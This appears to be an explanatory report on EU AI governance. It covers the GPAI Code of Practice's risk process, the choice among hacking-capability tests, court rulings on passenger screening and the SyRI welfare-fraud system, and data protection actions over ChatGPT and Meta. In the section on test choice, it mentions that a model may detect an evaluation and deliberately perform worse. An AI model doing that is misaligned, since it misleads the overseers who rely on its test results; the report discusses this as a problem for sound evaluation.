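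The signatory then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It may express the estimates as numbers or as labels such as "moderate" and "critical". Labels are easier to produce when evidence is scarce, but two companies can give the same label to very different risks.

Signatories set their own limits on acceptable risk. For the four compulsory risks, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. They must also add a safety margin, because testers may miss some of a model's capabilities and attackers may get around its safeguards. For example, a company might decide that a model needs extra protection once it can complete 50% of a set of expert hacking tasks. If the model completes 45% and the company thinks better prompting could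 add ten percentage points, it must treat the model as having reached the tier.

Signatories must set these criteria in advance, which CSET values as a way to stop companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. A signatory can still revise its framework if it records how and why, but it must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. A company could therefore raise a threshold shortly before a release, although officials would learn that it had done so.

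### Reducing the risks and reporting to the AI Office

If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead. It might filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or give access only to vetted users. If necessary, it must withhold the model or withdraw it from the market. It must also protect the model from theft, at a minimum by a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no prior access to the company. This security duty does not cover a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. After adding safeguards, the signatory repeats the assessment from the start.

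The signatory explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. The Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the signatory is acting in good faith and provides an interim version. The Code does not require the Office to approve a model before its release. The signatory must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. The signatory must also report serious incidents.

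The public learns much less, because signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises this for limiting outside scrutiny of companies' safety practices, but still considers the chapter much more rigorous than the companies' practices at the time.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

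The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists it alongside offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation and the automation of AI research. Signatories would have had to base their assessments on this list, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*. The second draft followed on 19 December 2024 (European Commission, *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*).

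The third draft, in March 2025, cut the compulsory list to the current four risks. Discrimination moved to an optional list with privacy, the environment, democratic processes and sexual abuse images. In the final Code, automating AI research became part of loss of control. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls for measures that are suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome, and that are stricter for "uncertain risks of severe harm". The drafters had by then received 336 responses to a survey on the second draft.

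On 28 March, three critics published a protest titled *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025). Laura Lazaro Cabrera worked for the European branch of the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, and David Evan Harris taught at the University of California, Berkeley. Both belonged to the working group of almost 1,000 people advising on the Code. Laura Caroli had helped write the AI Act as a European Parliament staffer. The three argued that a risk can become systemic simply because very many people use a model. They also pointed out that providers are often the only ones who can inspect their training data. Outside researchers found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a well-known image collection, only because it was open to them.

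To explain the change, the drafters wrote that risks to rights were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws" (quoted in CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark*, 2025). They also interpreted the Act as covering only risks that arise from high-impact capabilities. The open letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (CDT, 2025) answered two further arguments. One was that the Code should resemble the safety frameworks many companies already used. The signatories, who included the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, replied that all but one of those frameworks made no meaningful attempt to address human rights. The other was that harm to rights arises more clearly in finished products than in models, to which they replied that the way a company trains a model also affects people's rights. Some of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act rejected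 the drafters' interpretation of systemic risk in a separate letter.

Economic pressure may also have contributed. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a workshop that month said Europe had to reduce requirements on AI companies to avoid missing out on innovation. The workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous, so the remark is weak evidence of what the drafters thought.

The critics got part of what they wanted. The third draft listed the other risks for "potential consideration" and made risk tiers for them optional. The final Code requires signatories to go through the longer identification process and set acceptance criteria for every risk they identify. But discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, and a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

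### Risks specific to the most advanced models

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the problem to the Act itself, which requires a systemic risk to be "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, the whole category of risk would have to be absent from weaker models. Hardly any risks would then qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. On a broad reading, a risk need only come from an ability that advanced models happen to have, such as writing text, so nearly all would qualify. They would prefer the broad reading, but they conclude that the Act and the Commission's guidelines support a middle one, in which a risk is specific if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

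On this reading, a model poses a specific risk if it raises an amateur's chance of making a biological weapon from one in a million to one in ten thousand. It does not pose one by making as many false statements as its predecessor, even if those statements mislead many people.

False statements are the clearest gap, because hallucination rates tend to fall as models improve. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. If the rate falls from 40% to 29% while use triples, the number of false statements more than doubles. Both models are long out of date, but the same thing can happen with newer ones. Hacker and colleagues see only a narrow way to bring this risk within the Act, by arguing that advanced models do more harm per error because their falsehoods are more convincing.

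They are more confident that discrimination at scale counts as a systemic risk, although the evidence is mixed. Some training methods reduce open prejudice in larger models, but subtler bias appears to increase with size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. CDT cites a similar result for African American English, in which larger models understood the dialect better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. Hacker and colleagues add that more people use the most advanced models, and for more purposes. This last argument is weaker because popularity is not a capability, and a mediocre model with a billion users could spread bias further than an excellent one with a thousand. However, the Act's recitals state that systemic risk grows with reach as well as capability. A provider and the AI Office could therefore reasonably disagree about whether discrimination qualifies, which matters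 because the provider decides first.

The comparison with the most advanced models also creates what Hacker and colleagues call a moving target. When better models appear, an older one may no longer count as having systemic risk, although people use it in the same ways and it is no safer. Hacker and colleagues propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the rules on who has duties. Lawmakers could then recognise that a small image generator that "undresses" people poses a systemic risk, and still exempt small companies from some duties to spare them the cost.

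In a statement on the final text, the experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter instead ask the Commission to make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the compute threshold within a few years. They also recommend expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. Limiting the duties has a practical advantage, because a small office that must check hundreds of reports on bias, privacy and energy use will have less time for the one on biological weapons. But the limit is acceptable for people harmed by biased or inaccurate models only if other laws protect them.

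### How far other laws fill the gap

The protection depends on the product that uses the model. If the model that marks down foreign names is part of a hiring tool, the tool is a high-risk system and its maker must manage the risks to fundamental rights. But CDT points out that Article 9 covers only risks that the maker can reasonably reduce through system design or by providing technical information. The maker of a hiring tool usually cannot retrain another company's model, and the third draft did not require the model's provider to tell the toolmaker how it had checked for bias. More than a year after the drafters relied on the high-risk requirements, lawmakers also delayed them until December 2027. EU equality law already forbids employers to discriminate, whichever software they use, but a rejected applicant first has to discover the bias.

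If the model is instead part of a search engine or social network with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the company to assess risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. Hacker and colleagues think the DSA deals with systemic risk better than the AI Act does, partly because it isn't limited to the most advanced technology. In practice the assessments may be less thorough. CDT cites an early analysis which found that platforms had concentrated on risks from their users' behaviour and neglected those from the design of their services.

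A chatbot giving career advice might suggest lower salaries to people with foreign names. This use is not on the Act's high-risk list, and the DSA's duty to assess risks does not apply unless the chatbot is part of a very large platform or search engine. Data protection law may apply if the chatbot or its training data contains personal information, but bias against a group need not involve anyone's personal data. The drafters also mentioned the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies, but according to CDT it contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

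The drafters' reply is therefore strongest for very large platforms and, once the high-risk requirements apply, for hiring tools, and weakest for errors and bias in general chatbots. Most of the laws they mentioned also place the duty on a company that uses the model, although usually only the provider can retrain it.

### Choosing between three hacking tests

After identifying a risk, a provider has to decide how thoroughly to test for it. The Code generally calls for state-of-the-art methods, but it allows a less advanced one that can conclusively rule out the risk. Mougan and colleagues propose making this choice by asking whether a test is suitable, necessary and balanced. Their proposals came out of workshops that the AI Office held with outside researchers.

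A suitable test should be realistic, sensitive to differences between models, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. A test that every model passes, or that every model fails, provides little information. Vasilios Mavroudis and his colleagues apply these criteria to three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Mavroudis also helped develop the simplest of the three, HonestCyberEval.

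| Test | What the model has to do | What testers learn | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit planted flaws after receiving the relevant code | Clear failure suggests low risk, while success is only weak evidence of danger | Low setup and running costs |
| BountyBench | Carry out a wider range of attack tasks in conditions closer to those of security experts | How far the model gets, and how it fails | Several systems to set up, and more computing |
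| CyberGym | Find and exploit a larger and more varied set of flaws | The most statistically reliable picture of the three | Apparently the most expensive |

None of the three tests covers every kind of attack; all leave out attempts to break encryption, for example. Mougan and colleagues still consider them suitable, because a test only has to be informative about one concrete scenario.

The necessity step compares the tests with one another. Test A is unnecessary if there is a test B for which:

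information(B) ≥ information(A) and burden(B) < burden(A)

Suppose the three tests score 3, 6 and 9 for information and cost €10,000, €50,000 and €200,000. All three pass, because a provider cannot get as much information from a cheaper test. A fourth test that scored 5 and cost €80,000 would fail, because BountyBench would provide more information for €50,000. Mougan and colleagues reach the same result for the real tests, finding that each can provide a level of information that the other two cannot match at a lower burden. In reality, a single score cannot capture all the information a test provides. One test may be more realistic and another more reliable, and somebody then has to judge which matters more for the risk in question.

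Since all three tests can be necessary, the regulator has to choose between them at the balancing step. It considers how probable and severe the harm appears and how confident it is in that estimate. It also considers the provider's size, since a test that is trivial for Google may be excessive for a start-up. Constraints that a provider has imposed on itself count for less, so a company that leaves two days for testing before a launch could not easily complain that a test takes a week.

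Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to more expensive ones after an inconclusive or worrying result, which can save a lot of money. At the invented prices above, running HonestCyberEval on 20 models would cost €200,000. If 15 clearly failed and the other five went on to CyberGym, the total would be €1.2 million, compared with €4 million for running CyberGym on all 20. Evaluators stop testing only when they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk, which Mougan and colleagues connect with the precautionary principle.

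This procedure works only if a failed test means the model lacks the capability. A model may also fail because testers prompted it badly, or because it detected the test and deliberately did worse, which the Code includes in its definition of deception. A provider should look for signs of both before it accepts a failure as reassuring. The procedure is most useful for weaker models. It will save little at the frontier, because the most capable models are unlikely to fail a test that gives them so much help.

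### Whose burden counts

The burden in this balance is the provider's, although Mougan and colleagues also count disruption to its users' experience. The people a model might harm enter the other side only indirectly, through the estimated probability and severity of the harm.

That is reasonable for most decisions about testing, since a test in a controlled environment costs the provider money and rarely intrudes on anyone's rights. But it does not protect against risks the provider has left off its list. A test is suitable only if it provides information about a risk under assessment, so if a provider has concluded that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, the Code does not require even a cheap test for bias.

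## Passenger screening and welfare-fraud scoring: how courts test algorithms for proportionality

If a public authority's biased or mistaken program singles someone out, that person can also ask a court to decide whether the law behind the program is proportionate. European courts ruled on this question for telephone records, air passengers and welfare claimants before the AI Act existed. In the passenger and welfare cases, they also had to decide what to do about programs that outsiders could not inspect or might not understand.

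The strict form of this review began with a directive of March 2006 that obliged telephone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' calls, emails and internet use, though not the content, so that the police could consult them later. The campaign group Digital Rights Ireland challenged the directive in Dublin. The government of Carinthia and more than 11,000 other applicants challenged it in Austria, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *Digital Rights Ireland Ltd v Minister for Communications, Marine and Natural Resources* (2014). Both national courts asked the CJEU whether the directive was valid.

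The CJEU struck down the whole Data Retention Directive in April 2014. The directive affected practically everyone in Europe and had no clear and precise rules to limit its interference with rights to what was necessary. IPPT's *Data Retention Directive invalid because it exceeds the limits of proportionality* (2014) reproduces the court's finding that EU lawmakers had "exceeded the limits imposed by compliance with the principle of proportionality". According to *The Court of Justice and the Data Retention Directive*, the ruling introduced strict scrutiny of EU laws that seriously interfere with important rights.

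### Keeping the passenger law by reading it narrowly

Eight years later the CJEU upheld a law that went further by also requiring automated analysis. The law, a 2016 directive, covers passenger name records (PNR), which are the details airlines collect when someone books a flight, such as the itinerary, contact and payment details, and baggage. Airlines must send these records for every flight between the EU and other countries to a "passenger information unit" in the member state concerned. Before passengers arrive or depart, the unit compares the records with police databases. It may also check them against criteria meant to pick out people nobody yet suspects.

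Belgium extended the scheme to journeys within the EU, including by rail and road. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights organisation, challenged the law, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the CJEU. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU called the interference "undeniably serious". The scheme covered all passengers, whether or not there was reason to suspect them. Together, the records could reveal a person's travel habits, relationships, finances and even state of health. The directive required them to be kept for five years, so anyone who flew more often than once every five years could be in the database indefinitely.

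The judges accepted that fighting terrorism and serious crime can justify a serious interference with rights, but fighting ordinary crime cannot. They also found that the directive left the essence of the rights intact, since the records mainly concern air travel and the directive forbids processing sensitive data. But parts of the directive were too vague to meet the strict necessity standard. For example, its list of data included "general remarks", which could cover anything an airline employee typed.

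The judges applied the rule that if EU legislation can have more than one meaning, a court should prefer the one compatible with the Charter. They used this rule to narrow one provision after another instead of striking the directive down.

| What the directive appeared to allow | What it allows on the CJEU's reading |
|---|---|
| Collecting "general remarks" | Only the listed details about children travelling alone |
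| Collecting all payment information | Only how the passenger paid for the ticket, and its billing |
| Searching for any listed offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years | Only terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel |
| Keeping everyone's data for five years | After six months, only data on passengers for whom there is objective evidence of a risk |
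| Covering all flights within the EU | All flights only during a genuine terrorist threat, otherwise selected routes or airports |

The directive was valid with these limits, as FRA's *CJEU Case C-817/19* records, but national laws that went beyond them were not. The CJEU also held that a national court may not keep such a law in effect temporarily, although the CJEU itself temporarily kept the EU regulation in effect in the fingerprint case.

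Reading a law narrowly is less disruptive than striking it down, and it let the authorities keep a tool that had identified some dangerous passengers. But the limits are in a long judgment while the directive still contains the words "general remarks", so passengers are protected only if lawmakers and officials in each member state follow the judgment. The approach also requires wording that judges can narrow. They could use the list of details about children to limit "general remarks", but the 2006 directive on telephone records had little wording they could narrow.

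### Five wrong matches out of six

The CJEU took its error figures from the European Commission's review of the directive. In 2018 and 2019, human checks showed that the automated search had been wrong about at least five of every six people it identified.

This does not mean that the search was wrong about most passengers. Suppose a million passengers include 100 whom the police have good reason to examine. A program flags 80 of them, and it also flags one in every 2,500 of the others, or about 400 people:

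share of wrong matches = 400 ÷ (400 + 80) = 5/6

This hypothetical program correctly clears 99.96% of ordinary passengers, but most of its matches are wrong because the people it is meant to find are so rare. A company that scanned every chatbot prompt for attempts to build a biological weapon would have the same problem.

The judges held that the wrong matches limited the scheme's suitability but did not make it unsuitable, because the searches had already identified passengers who posed a risk. This is the usual lenient standard for suitability. The judges also mentioned dangerous passengers whom the search misses, the other 20 in the example, but gave no figure for them, so the figure of five in six covers only the wrong matches.

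The judges relied instead on human review, saying that the scheme's suitability "essentially depends" on it. A member of staff must check every match and may pass it on only on reasonable suspicion. If the person and the program disagree, the authorities must prefer the person's conclusion. The units must keep records of their checks and regularly revise the criteria to reduce wrong matches. The criteria must include circumstances that count in a passenger's favour and, even if neutrally worded, may not put people at a particular disadvantage because of characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion.

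### Why the judges ruled out self-learning systems

The directive allows searches against "pre-determined" criteria. The judges concluded that this word excludes self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review.

They added two reasons that do not depend on the wording. The scheme relies on human review as a safeguard, but a reviewer has nothing to check if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger. The passenger may also lose the right to an effective remedy, because it is hard to argue in court that a result was discriminatory without knowing what produced it.

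The ruling interprets one directive and describes systems that change themselves without supervision, so it is narrower than a ban on machine learning in policing. Developers can fix a model's parameters after training and before it is used, as they usually do with general-purpose models. A passenger information unit could argue that the criteria in such a model are pre-determined. But the argument about opacity would still apply, because a large neural network is difficult to explain even when it has stopped learning.

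### How secrecy decided the SyRI case

Two years before the passenger judgment, a Dutch court ruled against a program that may have been much simpler. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) concerned the Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), which the Dutch government used to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Government agencies could combine 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property and housing, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that these categories would not cover.

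SyRI gave points for each "risk indicator", with more points for less probable ones. If someone's total reached a cut-off, analysts examined the case and could issue a risk report. The report could stay on a register for two years, and the agencies did not have to tell the person about it.

Suppose a welfare-fraud program gives three points for renting several garages and five for a sudden rise in savings. If the cut-off is eight, the program flags only people who meet both indicators. Lowering it to five also flags people for the savings alone. A judge who does not know the indicators, the points or the cut-off cannot tell how many innocent people the program will flag. The Dutch state refused to disclose this information, arguing that citizens could use it to adjust their behaviour.

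A coalition of civil society groups took the state to court in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. They described SyRI as an untargeted dragnet that used deep learning, a form of machine learning based on large neural networks. The state replied that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing records. The judges wrote that they could not assess this account because the state had disclosed neither the model nor any other information they could verify. They were willing to assume that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but the law allowed for it.

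The state won on several points. The judges accepted its aim of combating fraud, noting its uncontested figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. They also rejected the argument that SyRI was unnecessary because its projects had produced no results, holding that Strasbourg case law did not require the state to prove in advance that SyRI worked.

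The judges found that SyRI did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. They could not check whether the indicators were valid, and they did not see how someone could contest a risk report without knowing how the program had reached it. Analysts checked the results for errors, but the state also kept secret how they made the final selection. The judges also could not tell whether SyRI discriminated. Agencies had used it only in "problem districts", and the judges saw a risk that it would link fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. Philip Alston, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extreme poverty, had told the court that SyRI threatened the rights of the poorest in particular, according to the American Society of International Law.

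No independent reviewer checked a project before it began. Each agency decided whether its own data were necessary, and the group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

The judges objected to secrecy without other legal safeguards to make up for it. They did not hold that secrecy is always disproportionate, so a state might be able to keep a model from the public if an independent body could inspect it. The CJEU later took a similar position on passenger data. While handling a case, the authorities need not show the passenger the criteria, but they must enable the passenger to understand how the criteria work. If the passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the program that applies them, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

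The Dutch judges held the gaps in the evidence against the state because the state had withheld that evidence. They relied partly on S. and Marper, a 2008 European Court of Human Rights judgment on DNA and fingerprint records, under which a country claiming a pioneer role in new technology bears "special responsibility for striking the right balance". The Dutch judges applied this to their own government even though it had not claimed to be a pioneer. *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper by the Strasbourg court's registry, opens with the same passage.

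This standard would be harder to meet with a frontier model. The Dutch state could have explained its points and cut-off but chose not to. A government that scored people with a large neural network could disclose every parameter and still be unable to explain a particular score. Tests of the model's accuracy and bias might then be the best evidence available, and neither judgment settles whether they would be enough.

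### Ending a programme

The Hague court declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect on the claimants or the people they represented. Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that the government did not appeal and that Rotterdam and several other municipalities had stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. A district court therefore ended a national programme without proof that the programme had led to wrongful accusations.

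The judges also did not have to decide whether SyRI was AI. That question can determine whether the AI Act applies, because the Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. If the state's description of SyRI was correct, a similar program could fall outside every risk tier.

The judgment did less to inform the public. The judges refused to order the state to disclose the risk models from two projects, partly because the claimants could use a separate administrative procedure. They also refused to order the data deleted. SyRI ended without the court establishing whether it had discriminated.

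### Six to eight years from law to judgment

All three laws were in place for years before a court ruled on them.

| Data collected | Law adopted or in effect | Judgment | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone and internet records | 15 March 2006 | 8 April 2014 | 8 years 1 month |
| Air passenger records | 27 April 2016 | 21 June 2022 | 6 years 2 months |
| Welfare and tax records (SyRI) | 1 January 2014 | 5 February 2020 | 6 years 1 month |

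If a government had started using ChatGPT to score welfare claimants on the day of its release in November 2022, a court working at the fastest of these speeds would rule at the end of 2028.

Faster rulings would remove only part of the delay. The Hague court ruled 22 months after the lawsuit began, but by then the law had been in effect for more than four years. The CJEU answered the Irish court's questions in 22 months and the Belgian court's in 32. Most of the delay came before the cases reached these courts, while opponents organised, found money and lawyers and, in the two EU cases, went through national courts.

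Legislators can draw on earlier judgments when they write new laws. The passenger directive's recitals state that it takes the CJEU's recent case law into account, and the directive forbids passenger information units to process data on religion or health. Learning from past cases helps little with a catastrophe, because the first serious failure may be irreversible.

### Whose rights, and against whom

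Two writers were among those who sued over SyRI. The judges declared their claims inadmissible because nothing suggested that SyRI had processed their data, and it was not enough that it could have processed almost anyone's. The case continued because Dutch law allows organisations to sue in the general interest.

An interference is easier to show when a law covers everyone. In the passenger case, the CJEU repeated that giving personal data to a public authority is itself an interference, even if the data are not sensitive and the person suffers no inconvenience. A traveller can therefore show an interference without having been wrongly matched, but some of their data must have been transferred. Releasing the imagined flaw-finding model involves no such transfer.

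All three cases also concerned programmes that the state ran or required by law. The airlines were involved only because the directive obliged them to hand over their records. Claims against private developers need a different legal basis, usually data protection law.

### Newer systems in 2025 and 2026

Judge Saadet Yüksel told a seminar in January 2025 that the European Court of Human Rights had not yet heard a case directly about AI but was likely to, according to the proceedings in the court's *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The registry's paper lists earlier case law on related technology, including the use of facial recognition to identify people exercising their freedom of expression.

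In 2026 Austria's data protection authority, a regulator rather than a court, ruled that the Vienna police had used facial recognition unlawfully. The police had compared a photograph from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and then investigated an innocent person, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* by epicenter.works, the digital-rights group that filed the complaint. The authority found no clear legal basis for the practice, so the police failed the first step of the proportionality test. Voice of Vienna's *Austrian Police Face Backlash Over Illegal Facial Recognition* (2026) reported the decision more than three years after the protest, which took place in March 2023. The decision still came before the AI Act's delayed high-risk requirements, which will cover this kind of photograph matching.

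Courts have also begun to make private scoring systems more transparent. *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (Janal, 2026) describes three CJEU judgments from 2023 and 2025 that limited data processing by private credit agencies and strengthened people's right to information. In the 2025 case, about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian branch, the CJEU held that people can demand an explanation of how an automated assessment used their data. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. SyRI lacked a similar safeguard. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a ruling for 21 October 2026 on how far the credit agency Schufa must explain its scores.

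In 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set narrow limits on software that lets the police search and combine large collections of data. Federal and state lawmakers have responded with a variety of new rules, two of which already face constitutional complaints, according to Bäuerle (2026) in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*. Rohrbach (2026) argues in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that bills to give such software to the federal police leave important questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered. According to Pfeffer (2026) in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, these tools will usually also count as high-risk AI under the AI Act, but many of the constitutional limits on them are still unsettled.

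## Data protection law applied to ChatGPT and Meta's model training

Data protection law binds private companies as well as the state, so regulators could use it against general-purpose models before the AI Act existed. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release and more than two years before the AI Act's duties for such models took effect.

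### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. The Garante learned of the bug from the press and opened an inquiry without waiting for a complaint. On 30 March its president issued an urgent order temporarily limiting OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there.

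The order covered much more than the bug. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which later closed its inquiry, the authority suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and had not told people about the training. It was also concerned that ChatGPT made false statements about real people and that children could use it without an age check.

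On 11 April the Garante suspended the order on nine conditions, which required OpenAI to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data in training, and show users a link to it before they signed up
- let users and non-users object to the use of their data for training
- let people have false statements about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased
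- base training on users' data on consent or "legitimate interest" instead of on its contract with them
- ask users their age at once, and propose a system for verifying it
- run an information campaign in the Italian media, on terms agreed with the Garante

OpenAI replied on 28 April that it had met the conditions due that month. It had chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis, added objection forms and begun asking new users for their date of birth. It was still researching how to correct false statements, although people could submit requests. For the campaign, OpenAI gave a newspaper interview and bought space in two papers without first agreeing the content with the Garante, which objected strongly.

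In December 2024 the Garante announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023. Of this, €9 million was for failures over legal basis, transparency and age checks, and €320,000 was for not reporting the bug to the Garante. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for the inadequate campaign.

OpenAI argued that the GDPR began to apply only once Europeans discovered ChatGPT, whose popularity it had not expected. The Garante answered that a company offering a free online service to the whole world must comply from the day of release. A company therefore could not wait to see whether a product succeeded before considering its effects on people's rights. OpenAI's first draft assessment of its legitimate interest was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's release.

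The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis before releasing ChatGPT. It did not decide whether training on public data was lawful, and it left the Irish authority to decide whether legitimate interest was sufficient.

### Why the fine fell

Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company with a main or single establishment in the EU deals mainly with that country's data protection authority in cross-border cases. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante began formal penalty proceedings. The Garante referred the infringements it considered ongoing to the Irish authority and kept those it considered finished.

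On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the entire decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, when a company gains a new establishment in another country, a pending case moves there unless an authority has already made a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the opinion concerned "mainly" continuing infringements, but the judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". The judge also objected that distinguishing continuing infringements from others would require a court to examine the infringements before it knew which authority could pursue them. The judge did not consider OpenAI's other nine grounds, including its complaints about the size of the fine.

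Lawyers disagree about whether the Irish data protection authority can take up the allegations against OpenAI. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, presumes that it will. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, doubts that it can, because its power comes from OpenAI's establishment in Ireland, which did not exist when ChatGPT was released. If it cannot, no authority could punish what OpenAI did at that time. The analysis adds that DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating, could end all those cases by opening an EU office shortly before the first fine.

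In its judgment, the court assumed that the file passes to Ireland, and the 2019 opinion was partly meant to prevent cases in which no authority takes the lead. But nobody has yet shown that the transfer works for conduct that had already ended. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026.

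The urgent order achieved more than the fine. Within weeks of the order, OpenAI had changed its privacy notice, its handling of objections and its sign-up process. Three years of further proceedings produced no ruling on whether the company had broken the law.

### The three steps of legitimate interest

The GDPR allows a company to process personal data only if it has one of six legal bases. Developers that scrape the web, copying pages automatically and in bulk, cannot ask everyone those pages mention for consent, and they have no contract with most of those people. They therefore usually rely on legitimate interest, and the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how authorities should check whether this basis applies.

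The developer must first identify an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real rather than speculative. Building a chatbot to assist users or improving the detection of threats to computer systems can qualify, but collecting data in case they become useful would not.

The processing must then be necessary, meaning that it serves the stated purpose and that no less intrusive method would achieve that purpose just as effectively. If a model trained without personal data would work as well, training on personal data is unnecessary. Authorities should also ask whether the developer needs all the personal data it uses.

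Finally, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the developer's interest. Authorities consider how sensitive the data are, how many people the processing affects, what consequences it may have and whether people could reasonably expect it. They also consider whether the information is public, but neither that nor a sentence in a privacy policy is decisive. The developer can strengthen its case with safeguards if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires.

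Suppose a developer wants to scrape a public forum where people discuss their depression. The developer's interest in building a chatbot passes the first step. At the second, an authority would ask whether the chatbot would work as well without this forum, or with invented names in place of real ones. Even if the developer could show that it needed the posts unaltered, it would have difficulty with the balancing test. The posts are about health, the people who wrote them have no relationship with the developer, and someone posting in 2012 would hardly have expected a company to train a language model on what they wrote.

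The EDPB's suggested safeguards include skipping such sites, respecting the files that site owners use to refuse scraping, and letting people opt out before collection begins. A developer that scraped only news reports about government ministers would find its scraping much easier to justify.

The test resembles the one the EU Court of Justice applied to fingerprints, except that the company applies it first and an authority may review the result later. The EDPB does not specify how much weight each factor in the balance should get and repeatedly calls for case-by-case assessment, so two authorities could reach different results on the same facts.

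### Meta's training before the Cologne court

The Irish authority had asked for the opinion because of a dispute with Meta. In June 2024 Meta announced that it would train its AI on what adults in Europe had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram, starting on 26 June. It postponed the plan after the Irish authority and others objected. The EDPB adopted its opinion that December, and Meta then presented a revised plan. After further recommendations from the Irish authority, Meta added measures including a right to object and the removal of some identifying details. The authority then let the training go ahead but told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

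On 12 May 2025, the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction against Meta's model training. It argued that Meta had not shown that the training was necessary and proportionate, and that the safeguards would achieve little in practice. The court refused the injunction on 23 May, four days before the training was due to begin.

The Cologne court (OLG Köln) held that the AI Act does not displace the GDPR and that legitimate interest was the only legal basis available to Meta. The training therefore had to pass all three steps of the legitimate interest test, and the court found that it did. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, several facts favoured Meta in the balancing step. The company used only posts that adult users had chosen to make public, removed details such as addresses and number plates, announced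 the plan in 2024, and told users that they could object.

Meta could notify its users through its own apps and give them time to object. A developer that scrapes a stranger's blog usually has no such relationship with the author, so the judgment is weaker support for companies that train on the open web.

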